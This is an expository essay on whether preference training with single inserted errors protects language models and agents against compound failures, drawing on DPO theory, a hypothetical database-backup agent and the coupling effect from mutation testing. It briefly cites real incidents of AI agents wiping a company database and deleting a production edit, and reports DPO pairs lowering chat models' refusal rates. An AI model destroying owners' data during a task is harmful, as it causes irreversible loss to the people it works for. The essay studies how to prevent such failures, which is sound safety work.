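# Does training on outputs with a single inserted error protect an AI model against compound failures?

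## Single errors, compound failures and the argument that links them

A large language model is a program that takes a text and continues it. It gets its general abilities from training on a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to make some kinds of output more likely and others less. Safety training is the part of this later stage that aims to prevent harm. A chatbot should refuse to help build a weapon. An agent, a model that runs commands and uses tools as well as answering, should also not destroy files that their owner wants to keep.

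Much safety training uses preference pairs. Each pair contains two outputs for the same prompt, one labeled better and the other worse, and training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, does this without a separate scoring model. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety alignment, describes several ways to account for harm. Safe RLHF trains one model to score how good an answer is and a second to score how harmful it is, then optimizes the first score while keeping the second within a limit. SafeDPO simply swaps the labels when the better output is unsafe and the worse one is safe.

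Often both outputs come from the model itself. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes one method, which samples several answers to a prompt and scores each for helpfulness and harm. The winner is the safe answer with the best combination of the two scores, and the loser is the most harmful answer. If none of the sampled answers is safe, the method drops the prompt. Two answers chosen this way usually differ in many ways besides safety, including wording and length, and a single pair does not show which of the differences matters.

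An edited negative, which is a bad training output made by changing one small thing in a good output, avoids that problem. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to mathematics in a method called RISE. A model attempts a problem five times, and a solution with the right final answer serves as the good output. The same model is then told to introduce an error into each step of that solution by replacing, swapping or deleting something. Only about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) change per step, and a filter discards edits that stray too far from the original text. The kinds of error came from the models' own solutions. For the model Qwen2-7B, slips inside an otherwise sensible step, such as a miscalculation or a dropped term, made up about 75% of all errors. Training raised that model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 52.2% to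 59.9%, but the training set also contained ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions, so the gain cannot be attributed to the edits alone.

Other groups also create flawed training examples by altering good ones. *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) has a model rewrite good answers to include a factual mistake, a logical flaw or a fabrication. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) takes its rejected answers from a weaker model when that model has made a suitable mistake, and otherwise minimally corrupts the correct answer. In safety research, *SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language models to write out a safety check as a sequence of named steps before they answer. For the rejected half of 18,654 pairs, it degrades a good sequence, for instance by omitting an essential step or inserting the wrong one.

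Negative examples with a single inserted error each isolate one thing that can go wrong. A compound failure requires two or more errors or steps, and it is an open question whether training on single errors protects a model against compound failures.

### Acting, judging and repairing

The answer may depend on which of three candidates is trained on the edited negatives. The most obvious is the model that acts, which learns to produce the original output rather than the edited one, as in RISE and SaFeR-ToolKit.

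A verifier judges outputs or proposed actions but does not produce them. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail of this type for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The guardrail takes an image of the scene and a proposed action, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of risk. Its data include trajectories (the full sequences of steps a model takes on a task) in which the researchers marked a single step as the risky one and inserted further steps that remove the hazard.

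In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) trained a small model as a self-corrector, which takes a faulty output and returns a repaired one. The outputs were loop invariants, the statements about a program's loop that a proof checker needs to verify the program. They spoiled each correct invariant with one of 26 editing rules, ran the checker to get its error message, and trained the model to recover the original from the spoiled invariant and the message. On 472 test programs, the best version of their Gemma model got 50.8% through the checker at the first attempt, up from 8.1% before training. They also applied several edits on top of one another, and these stacked errors made better training data than single ones. If single errors taught everything that combinations teach, stacking should not have helped, so this is a small piece of evidence that single errors are not sufficient.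 However, it comes from one narrow task, and stacked edits may help simply because they are more varied.

### A database, a backup and four kinds of compound failure

Agents sometimes destroy data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports a case that took nine seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server. An invented, less dramatic case is more useful for breaking failures into their parts.

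A company's database holds 10,000 customer records, the oldest from 2010. An agent must back up the database to an archive disk, check the backup, delete the 2,000 records that are more than seven years old, and report what it did. Negative examples are easy to make by editing one good trajectory. An edited version might delete all records more than six years old, skip the check, or give a wrong number in the report. Each version has a single error, which a reviewer could identify by comparing it with the original.

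Compound failures of the same job come in four kinds. In the first, the errors add up. For example, the agent leaves the customers' attachments out of the backup and also deletes 40 records that were a few days too recent to delete. Neither mistake affects the other, so the damage is the sum of the two. Repetition has the same effect. An agent that wrongly deletes three records every night will have removed more than a thousand by the end of the year, although no single night's loss is a disaster.

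In other cases one error causes the next. The archive disk fills up, the backup stops after 6,000 records, and the agent mistakes the truncated file for a complete one. It then finds 6,000 records in the backup and 10,000 in the database. Because it has already accepted the backup as complete, it makes the far worse error of deleting the 4,000 "surplus" records from the database to fix the mismatch.

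Errors can also hide each other. Suppose the backup command takes a start date, which should be 2010, and the check counts the records in the database from its own start date. The 500 oldest records are from before 2012.

| Start date in backup | Start date in check | Records in backup | Records counted by check | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2010 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Counts match, backup is complete |
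| 2012 | 2010 | 9,500 | 10,000 | Mismatch, agent stops |
| 2010 | 2012 | 10,000 | 9,500 | Mismatch, agent stops |
| 2012 | 2012 | 9,500 | 9,500 | Counts match, and the deletion destroys the only copy of 500 records |

Either wrong date alone raises an alarm, but when both are present they match, so the agent goes ahead. This is masking, in which one fault cancels the visible effect of another on a given input.

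Finally, some changes are harmless alone but harmful together. For example, the agent might save the backup in the temporary folder, then empty that folder at the end of the job. A strict reviewer might object to the choice of folder, but the backup is safe there as long as nobody empties it, and emptying a temporary folder is ordinary tidying as long as it holds nothing of value. Together, the two changes leave no copy of 2,000 records. This case is difficult for edited negatives because neither change alone makes the trajectory clearly worse, so neither yields a pair with a clear loser.

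Software engineers classify faults in much the same way. *Debugging the Undebuggable* (Al-Bataineh, 2025) sorts the relations between two faults in a program into independence, cascading, masking and synergy. When two faults are independent, the visible failure each one causes is the same whether or not the other is present. In a cascade, one fault makes the program run faulty code that it would otherwise never have reached. Synergy, as the paper's prose describes it, corresponds to the temporary folder example. The paper's formula for synergy is unusable because it requires each fault both to cause an observable failure on its own and to cause none. Masking is narrower in the paper than in the database example. It occurs when a severe failure, typically a crash, stops the program before a later fault can show any effect. If the agent crashed during the backup, it would never reach a faulty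 deletion, and the customers' records would be safe for the time being. Two wrong dates that agree are more dangerous, because the job appears to have gone well.

*SafeBranch* (2026) offers some evidence on how often the danger of a step depends on what came before. It collects preference pairs from an embodied agent's unsafe runs, each pair splitting into a safe and an unsafe branch at one decision. Of 743 candidate pairs, 390 (52%) needed information from an earlier action or state to explain why the unsafe action was unsafe. A verifier that saw only the last action would therefore have lacked the information to flag about half of the unsafe actions. This does not mean that half the runs contained two errors, because the earlier step may have been harmless.

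### Mutation testing on a four-line program

Software testing faced a similar problem decades ago. A test runs a program on some input and compares the result with the correct one. When a program passes a collection of tests, called a test suite, the pass doesn't show whether the suite is thorough or nearly useless. Mutation testing measures how good the suite is by planting faults in the program and counting how many cause a test to fail.

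This small function, of a kind the database agent might use, gives the number of years by which a record has passed the seven-year limit, or zero if it has not:

```
def years_over(age):
    if age > 7:
        return age - 7
    return 0
```

A mutant is a copy of the program with a small artificial fault. A test kills a mutant when it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Here are four mutants and what they return on two tests, one with age 10 (right answer 3) and one with age 5 (right answer 0).

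| Change | Age 10 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|
| `age > 7` becomes `age < 7` | 0, killed | −2, killed |
| `age - 7` becomes `age + 7` | 17, killed | 0, survives |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 3, survives | 1, killed |
| `age > 7` becomes `age >= 7` | 3, survives | 0, survives |

A suite with only the age 10 test kills two of the four mutants, and adding the age 5 test kills a third. No test can kill the last one because it is an equivalent mutant, one that behaves exactly like the original program. Its code handles a record differently only when the age is exactly 7, and there it returns 7 − 7, which is zero, the same as the original.

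*An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) defines the mutation score as killed mutants divided by all generated mutants, which gives 75% here. Even a perfect suite can score below 100% on this definition, because the total includes equivalent mutants, which no test can kill. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) excludes equivalent mutants from the total, which gives three out of three. No general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent, so in practice a person has to check.

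That chapter also shows how surviving mutants can help find real faults. Its example is a program that converts line endings between operating systems. Seven tests killed only one of the program's four mutants, which showed the need for another test, a file that mixes two kinds of line ending. The new test exposed a real fault in the original program, which one of the authors had been using regularly and believed to be correct.

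A mutant that fails on nearly every input is little help in judging the tests, so the chapter counts a mutant as useful only if it differs from the original on a small part of the test cases. Rao and colleagues similarly think that edited negatives make the best training material when the error is moderate, neither glaring nor almost right.

All four mutants in the table are first-order, meaning that each has one change. A higher-order mutant has several. Fixing a real bug may also take several changes, so mutation testing relies on two hypotheses to link tests for small planted faults to real bugs. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state the competent programmer hypothesis, that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one. This narrows the search from all possible programs to a neighbourhood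 of the program under test, which they write as Φ. Φ is still too large to check exhaustively, so they pick a small subset μ, the mutants, and ask whether test data that distinguish the program from every non-equivalent program in μ also distinguish it from every non-equivalent program in Φ. The coupling effect is the hypothesis that they do, usually stated as the claim that tests which detect all simple faults in a program also detect most complex faults in it. According to *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021), several rigorous studies support the coupling effect, but the evidence on the competent programmer hypothesis is inconclusive.

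### The argument

The resemblance to safety training is easy to see. An edited negative is to a good output roughly what a first-order mutant is to a program, and a compound failure looks like a higher-order one. If tests for small faults catch most big ones, perhaps training against small errors prevents most big failures. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Edited negatives really are worse than the originals.
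2. They stand in for the failures that models really have.
3. Compound failures break down into separable single ones.
4. Training on a pair does for a model what adding a test does for a test suite.

Therefore, training on edited negatives protects against compound failures.

This argument, reconstructed by analogy, applies a hypothesis about programs and tests to models and training. Nothing in mutation testing guarantees that the hypothesis also holds for them.

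The requirement that edits make things worse corresponds to the problem of equivalent mutants. In RISE, Xu and colleagues assume that changing almost any number or symbol breaks a step of a mathematical solution, which is mostly reasonable for arithmetic. The assumption is much less safe for an agent's actions, since a backup works just as well in one archive folder as in another.

The claim that edited negatives can stand in for real failures plays the same role here as the competent programmer hypothesis does in software testing. Rao and colleagues call it crucial that injected errors closely resemble real mistakes. If the database agent always gets its dates right but fails because it trusts truncated files, training it on a thousand pairs with wrong dates will probably help little.

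The only part of the argument specific to compound failures is the condition that the faults be "separable". Faults are separable when they affect each other only by passing on a changed value, so that each keeps its own behaviour. The truncated backup fits this fairly well, because the backup step passes on a bad file and the agent's way of dealing with a mismatch is wrong whatever produced the mismatch. Strongly interacting faults cannot be separated and together behave like a new fault. The temporary folder seems clearly to be such a case, because each of the two changed steps has little wrong with it on its own.

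The argument is weakest where it compares a training pair to a test, because a test suite detects faults, whereas training changes behaviour. Of the three models one can train, only the verifier does a job like a test suite's. The comparison is close in that case, because a verifier that accepts the good trajectory and rejects the edited one has killed the mutant. A self-corrector must also repair the error it detects. An acting model may prefer the original to the edit when shown both, yet still make mistakes when it writes its own trajectory.

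Training on single errors can make a compound failure rarer even if nobody ever detects that failure. Suppose that the agent puts the wrong start date into the backup in 10% of runs and into the check in 10% of runs, independently. Both errors then occur together in 1% of runs, and comparing the counts does not reveal them. If training halves each error rate, the errors occur together in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of runs, a quarter of the original rate. The reduction is smaller if both wrong dates come from one misreading of how far back the database goes. The errors then occur together in 10% of runs before training and 5% after. Training should not reduce the temporary folder failure, because there is no reason it would make either change rarer.

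Another difference is that a test keeps catching its fault however many tests are added to the suite, whereas training on a new pair can weaken what the model learned from earlier pairs, because it adjusts the same weights.

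## What a model learns from two nearly identical outputs

Whether a training pair works like a test depends on what the pair does to the model's weights. For DPO one can work this out on paper, because the method has a simple loss (the number that training reduces). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, write it as an average over all pairs. For a single pair it is

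$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the better output and $y^-$ the worse one. The model in training has weights $\theta$ and gives an output $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Each fraction compares an output's current probability with its probability at the start, so the square bracket, called the margin, measures how much the better output has gained on the worse one. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The larger the positive number $\beta$, the smaller the margin needed to make the loss low. At the start the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss approaches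 zero as the margin grows.

### The shared beginning cancels

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) = \prod_k \pi_\theta(y_k|x, y_{<k})$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Now suppose that the two outputs have the same first $m$ tokens. Each of those tokens adds some quantity to the good output's side of the margin and exactly the same quantity to the bad output's side. Subtracting one side from the other leaves only the later tokens in the margin $\Delta$:

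$$\Delta = \sum_{k>m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_k|x, y^+_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_k|x, y^+_{<k})} - \sum_{k>m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_k|x, y^-_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_k|x, y^-_{<k})}$$

The terms for the shared beginning cancel whatever the weights are, so they also drop out of the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. Only the edited token and the tokens after it contribute to the training signal.

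In this example, the database agent writes the command "delete over 7 years", and the edited negative is "delete over 6 years". The probabilities are made up.

| Token | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| over | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 7 (good output) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 6 (edited output) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| years, after 7 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| years, after 6 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

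Multiplying the probabilities down the table shows that the good command's probability falls from 0.216 to 0.176 and the edited one's from 0.108 to 0.022. The margin is log(0.176/0.216) − log(0.022/0.108), or about 1.37. The last four rows alone give the same margin, and changing the "after" values for "delete" and "over" would not affect it. With β at 0.4, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.46.

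The word "years" appears in both commands but does not cancel, because it follows a 7 in one and a 6 in the other. Training has therefore made an ordinary word less likely after a 6, and in long outputs such effects add up. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to extract information from text as structured records, using negatives that alter a single label or link, or add or drop one record. They found that a visible share of DPO's updates went to brackets, field names and other formatting, and less to the few tokens that determine whether a record is correct.

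### What happens after the first error

An edited negative matches a good output until the inserted error, so the text is correct up to the one point where the loss compares a right token with a wrong one. The loss only lowers the probability of the tokens after the error, and training includes no better continuation from the same mistake.

This can even work against recovery. Suppose the good trajectory ends with the agent saving a log of every deletion, and the edited trajectory deletes too many records and then saves the log too. Training on the whole trajectories lowers the probability of everything after the bad deletion, including saving the log, which the owner would need to repair the damage. The effect is probably small, since the same pair also favours saving the log after a correct deletion. RISE avoids it by ending both trajectories at the edited step, but then the pair contains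 nothing about later steps.

The consequence for compound failures is clearest when one error causes the next. If the agent accepts a truncated backup in 4% of runs and then deletes the "surplus" records in half of those, the whole cascade occurs in 2% of runs. When training on edited negatives halves the rate of the first error, the cascade falls to 1%. The agent still deletes the records half the time after accepting a bad backup, because no training pair starts from that mistake. If the two errors were independent, the rate of both occurring together would fall to a quarter of its original value, as it did with the two wrong dates, because each error can occur after a correct beginning and training can therefore reduce both.

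A model may still generalize, because the same weights produce its behaviour whether an output begins well or badly. For example, a model that has learned not to delete records needlessly may also refrain from deleting them when its backup is faulty. The loss neither guarantees this generalization nor rules it out.

The shared beginning does not have to be correct, though. In the temporary folder case, both outputs could start by saving the backup in that folder, and then one could empty the folder while the other leaves it alone. The output that empties the folder is clearly worse, so the pair trains the model not to empty a folder that holds the only backup. Training models to recover from inserted errors relies on the same idea. But someone has to know about the dangerous combination before they can write the pair, and the argument from single errors was supposed to remove the need to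 know all the combinations in advance.

### When the good output becomes less likely too

In the worked example, the probability of the good command fell from 0.216 to 0.176 while the loss improved. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. Pal and colleagues described it in *Smaug* (2024) and linked it to pairs with a low edit distance, meaning that few insertions, deletions or substitutions are needed to turn one text into the other. They proposed DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty when the good output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

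In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon and showed that training on a single prompt can produce it. They used DPO to train small models on one prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, while "Yes" and some other tokens became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

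If training could adjust each token's score separately, the preferred token would always gain probability. It can lose probability because the scores depend on shared weights. A model turns the text so far into an internal vector and scores each possible next token by how well the token's own vector matches it. In a simplified example where "No" is preferred to "Never", each vector is a single number, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes", and a token's score is its number times the text's number. Raising the text's number by 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, so "No" gains on "Never", as intended. But it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1, so "Yes" gains on both. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for real vectors, which have many more dimensions. They show that the other tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point in the direction from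 the rejected token's vector to the preferred token's vector.

The same thing can happen to tokens in the shared beginning. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) works out the effect of one small training step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin, $\phi$ the gradient of the log-probability of any one token, and $\eta$ the step size. Then, approximately,

$$\text{change in margin} = \eta\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\|g\|^2, \qquad \text{change in } \log p = \eta\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\phi\cdot g$$

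The second quantity can be negative, although the first cannot. A token such as "delete" contributes nothing to $g$, but its probability depends on weights that $g$ changes. Changing those weights can lower the token's probability, and the loss does not measure this drop.

The problem seems to get worse when the two outputs share a long beginning. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes pairs that differ only in their last token, in a simplified model where only the final layer learns. In that analysis, a longer shared beginning makes it more likely that both outputs' probabilities rise together or fall together. A single edit near the end of an agent's long trajectory creates a similar situation.

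Training on two similar outputs can make a model much less safe. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe prompts twice each, labeled refusals as better than compliance, and trained the models on the resulting pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the prompts before training and 33.4% after it. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal over another, and probability shifted from refusing to complying. When the worse output is made by inserting an error, it really is bad if the edit worked, unlike the worse output in most of these pairs. However, pairs of two compliant answers, where the worse answer is also bad, lowered refusal rates too.

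In tests on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, edit distance predicted displacement poorly. A score based on the model's internal vectors predicted it much better. The score measures how strongly the summed vectors of the two outputs overlap, relative to the good output's overlap with itself. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse and raised refusal rates. It worked better than adding a term that rewards the good output's likelihood.

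This does not show that edited negatives are safe. UltraFeedback's answers come from several different models, so even its closest pairs are probably much further apart than a text and a one-token edit of it. The score also cannot distinguish harmful edits from harmless ones when two outputs differ only in the last token, because the two sums are then identical and the score is exactly zero.

Fodeh and colleagues come closer to a direct test because their negatives are minimal edits. On a set of messages between patients and clinicians, further training with plain DPO lowered the main labeling score for four of six models, with changes ranging from −5.1 to +3.4 points. DPO-Positive did about as well as plain DPO. Their own method, which adds a likelihood term for each token of the good output whose probability is below a threshold (0.87 in their reference setup), raised the score for all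 six models, by 4.5 points on average. A likely reason DPO-Positive did worse is that it checks the probability of the whole output, so gains on many easy tokens can hide a loss on the one that matters.

Researchers were still working on displacement in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to drive the probabilities of both outputs to zero, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) stresses that the loss does not control which other outputs gain the lost probability. Chen and colleagues object to discarding similar pairs because they may still carry useful information. Their method, ComPO, tries small random changes to the weights, checks whether each one makes the good output more likely and the bad output less likely, and combines the results into an update.

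Training on a new pair can therefore weaken what the model learned from earlier pairs, and can even make the model less likely to write the new pair's preferred output.

### What RISE gained

Xu and colleagues expected this and added a safeguard to RISE. For each problem, they pick one edited pair at random (three for the Llama models) and add an ordinary pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. They then train with DPO plus a likelihood term, which applies only when the model being trained gives the correct solution a lower probability than the reference model does.

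The guard mattered less than one might expect from Razin and colleagues' results. Qwen2-7B scored 59.4% on MATH without it and 59.9% with it. Leaving out either the edited pairs or the ordinary ones lowered the score to about 58%, so the edited pairs alone can produce most of the gain.

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues report a more informative comparison, with a model they fine-tuned on only the same correct solutions.

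| Qwen2-7B, score in % | Before training | Correct solutions only | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 85.4 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| MATH | 52.2 | 59.1 | 59.9 |
| ZebraLogic (cells of logic puzzles) | 21.5 | 12.5 | 23.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43.9 | 31.1 | 47.5 |

The abstract gives the gain on MATH as 7.9 points, but the scores differ by 7.7. On mathematics, training on the bad outputs as well as the good ones added less than one point over training on the good ones alone. The bad outputs helped more in other areas. Fine-tuning on correct solutions made the model worse at logic and programming, while RISE made it slightly better at both. On the programming tests, it solved about six more of HumanEval's 164 problems and gained 0.2 points on MBPP. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 60.3% to 67.6% on HumanEval but fell from 13.5% to 12.0% on ZebraLogic cells.

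On AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the larger models gained nothing. Qwen2-72B solved four before and after training, and Llama-3.1-70B solved seven both times. Xu and colleagues attribute this to models failing on these problems for reasons other than subtle errors. Thirty problems are too few to rule out a small gain, but the explanation fits their count of errors on MATH, where RISE reduced the kinds of error it inserts, while other errors, mainly misunderstandings of the problem, became more common than before training.

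The MATH result does not show whether the training protects a model against compound failures, even though the solutions have many steps. A solution usually fails if even one step is wrong, so making single errors rarer is enough to raise the score. A compound failure needs at least two errors, and a benchmark that grades only final answers does not separate solutions with two errors from those with one. The error count does not separate them either, because GPT-4o, which did the counting, recorded only the first error in each solution.

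### How wrong should the bad output be?

RISE keeps its edits small. Rao and colleagues tested this choice by having Qwen2.5-7B rewrite good answers with different amounts of error, then training it on the results. Their labels, from minor to critical, refer mainly to how many errors an answer contains, not how much harm it would do. The table shows three of the seven measures in the average. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

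| Errors in the bad answers | Average | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 64.3 | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Minor: few | 66.4 | 57.3 | 64.4 | 49.8 |
| Moderate: some | 67.4 | 56.7 | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| Major: many | 68.5 | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 |
| Critical: almost all wrong | 64.4 | 53.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 |

On average, answers with many errors trained the model better than answers with few, until almost everything in them was wrong. On its face, this counts against minimal edits. It also suggests that combined errors may be worth including in training for their own sake, which agrees with King and Koutavas's result for stacked edits.

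The average is only limited evidence, though. On MATH the order is reversed, and minor errors did best. On GSM8K every version left the model worse than before training. The advantage of many errors over few comes mostly from GSM8K and truthfulness. Rao and colleagues also report only one random seed, and they trained mainly with KTO, which scores each output by itself instead of in pairs, so the shared text may not cancel out as it does in DPO.

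The case for minimal edits is that they isolate the cause of the preference. In *DCRM*, by contrast, Huang and Goyal (2025) took every good answer from a stronger model and every bad answer from a weaker one. The model in training picked up differences in style between the two, such as the stronger model's greater use of emojis. Llama-3.2-1B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell from 14.2% to 10.3%.

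Huang and Goyal propose judging a pair by its difference in quality divided by its total difference, which is the edit distance plus the gap in log-probability. Across their datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement from training. The correlation was 0.43 for the difference in quality alone and −0.51 for edit distance alone, so closer pairs tended to work better. Their pairs were still more than 300 tokens apart on average, so applying the result to ten-token edits is an extrapolation. The ratio offers a way to reconcile the two sides, because an answer with many inserted errors differs more from the original, but the ratio can stay high if most of the differences are errors.

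Some related evidence comes from safety training. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a prompt reduces a model's uncertainty about each answer in a pair. They split 20,000 pairs into two halves, one with answers that were close on this measure and one with answers that were far apart. Training on the close half produced smaller margins but safer models. For Mistral-7B, the difference was 1.28 points on StrongReject and 4 points on XSTest, two safety benchmarks. An output and its edited copy should usually be close on this measure because they share most of their text, but Zhao and colleagues did not test edited pairs.

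Another drawback of putting several errors into one bad output is that, with DPO, learning to avoid one error can slow learning to avoid the others. The size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at one half and shrinks as the margin $\Delta$ grows, whichever error the margin comes from. Suppose a bad trajectory contains a wrong date and a skipped check. If training makes the wrong date a thousand times less likely relative to the right one, that alone cuts the updates to about an eighth of their original size when β is 0.4, even if the agent still skips the check as often as before. If each error had its own pair, learning the date would not shrink the updates for the check.

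## The coupling effect: what it claims, why it might hold and what was measured

The step from single errors to compound failures depends on the coupling effect, which began as practical advice to programmers. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) suggested that programmers could save work by testing for simple errors, because the same tests would also catch most complex ones. According to published notes on the paper, the three considered the effect an empirical principle that nobody could hope to prove. They tried it on Fortran programs, where tests that were adequate for simple errors detected every one of a selection of more than 22,000 higher-order mutants.

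They had to use a selection because the number of combinations grows so quickly. *Test Adequacy Assessment using Program Mutation* (Mathur, 2006) gives the example of FIND, a 28-line Fortran program with 528,906 second-order mutants.

Offutt returned to the question in two papers, *The Coupling Effect: Fact or Fiction?* (1989) and *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* (1992). Liu's reading notes on *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect* include its definitions. A programmer can fix a simple fault with a single change to one statement, while a complex fault needs more than that. Offutt also separated two hypotheses that had shared one name:

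- The mutation coupling effect: tests that kill all first-order mutants of a program also kill a large percentage of its higher-order mutants.
- The general coupling effect: tests that detect all simple faults in a program also detect most of its complex faults, whether or not a mutation tool could have produced them.

Both are claims about most cases, because it is possible to construct complex faults that escape tests for simple ones.

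Offutt's experiments tested the first hypothesis. Bybro (2003), in *A Mutation Testing Tool for Java Programs*, reports the figures for one program, similar to a standard exercise that classifies triangles by their sides. It had 951 first-order mutants and 350,982 second-order ones. Offutt built a test suite that killed all the first-order mutants, then ran it on the second-order mutants and killed all but ten, or 99.997%. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2017), in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, summarize the early work more cautiously, saying that the tests killed up to 99% of second-order mutants and 99% of the third-order mutants sampled.

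These numbers are impressive, but they don't show that the general coupling effect holds. Bybro points out that nobody knew whether higher-order mutants resemble the complex faults in real programs. Even if the mutation coupling effect carried over perfectly to model training, training on outputs with one inserted error would protect a model against outputs with several inserted errors, but protecting it against the compound failures it produces by itself would require something like the general coupling effect.

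### How a test for one fault finds another

Budd and colleagues traced one case of coupling in an IBM statistics routine that sorts measurements into intervals. Its settings include the number of intervals and an upper limit. Other researchers had planted a fault that made one line of the routine read the upper limit instead of the number of intervals.

One mutant of this routine changes a different line, so that a measurement is compared with 1 instead of with the upper limit. To kill it, a tester needs a measurement below 1 but above the upper limit, so the upper limit must also be below 1. With such a limit, the planted fault sets the number of intervals to zero or less. The routine then tries to write outside its storage, and the tester discovers a fault unrelated to the mutant.

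The planted fault is a single wrong subscript, so the example does not show what happens when two faults combine. It does show that much of the power of mutation testing comes from making the tester look for an unusual input, which then exposes other problems. Making an edited negative involves no such search, because whoever makes the pair already has the prompt, the good output and the place where the bad one differs. Training on the pair also does not put the model in any new situation.

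Bybro describes a more general explanation from Offutt and Hayes. Every fault has a failure region, the set of inputs on which it makes the program give a wrong result. A fault with a large failure region is easy to detect. If each large region overlaps heavily with the failure region of some small change to the program, then tests designed to detect the small changes will also detect the faults with large regions. On this account, the coupling effect depends on which inputs fail, so it could hold for some kinds of program but not others.

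Budd and colleagues proved that coupling holds for two restricted kinds of program: those written in a small subset of the programming language LISP, and decision tables. A decision table is a list of rules that each give the actions to take for some combination of answers to yes-or-no questions. A rule can mark a question as "don't care", and each mutant changes one "don't care" to a yes or a no. If every rule leads to a different set of actions and a few milder conditions hold, tests that kill all these mutants distinguish the table from every other consistent table with the same questions and actions, no matter how many entries differ.

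They also show what can happen when several rules lead to the same actions. For example, suppose a table has four questions and one action. The correct table calls for the action when the first and third answers agree, but a faulty version calls for it when the second and fourth agree. Eight tests are enough to kill every mutant of the correct table, which gives the suite a perfect mutation score. The faulty table passes all eight tests but is wrong on the other eight of the 16 possible inputs.

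The proof fails here because the table's four rules share only two possible results, acting and not acting. The number of possible results is also central to the more general theories of masking.

### Wah's chain of functions

Wah (1995) studied the problem with a mathematical model in *Fault coupling in finite bijective functions*. Confusingly, Wah uses "fault coupling" to mean that tests detect faults separately but miss them in combination, which should be rare if the coupling effect holds.

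In Wah's model, a program is a chain of $q$ functions, each of which takes the previous one's output as its input. All inputs and outputs come from the same set of $n$ values. In the basic case the functions are bijective, so different inputs always give different outputs. A fault replaces one of the functions with another, and every replacement is equally likely. Wah found that a single test that detects each of two faults separately misses their combination with a probability of about $1/n$. With two tests, the probability is about $1/n^2$.

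The position of the faults also matters. In the model Gopinath and colleagues describe, if $p$ fault-free functions follow the last faulty one, a single test misses the combination with a probability of about $(p+1)/n$. Intuitively, this is because functions in real programs can give the same output for different inputs, so each further function is another chance for the wrong value to produce the same output as the right one.

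This is why Wah predicts that coupling weakens as programs grow. If exactly two functions are faulty and their positions are random, the probability averaged over all positions is $(q+1)/3n$. With 1,000 possible values, that is 0.1% for a chain of two functions and 1% for a chain of 29. The approximation holds only while the chain has far fewer functions than there are possible values, and Wah considers coupling unreliable when the two numbers are close.

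For programs with any number of faults, Wah estimates how many faulty versions survive a set of $r$ tests:

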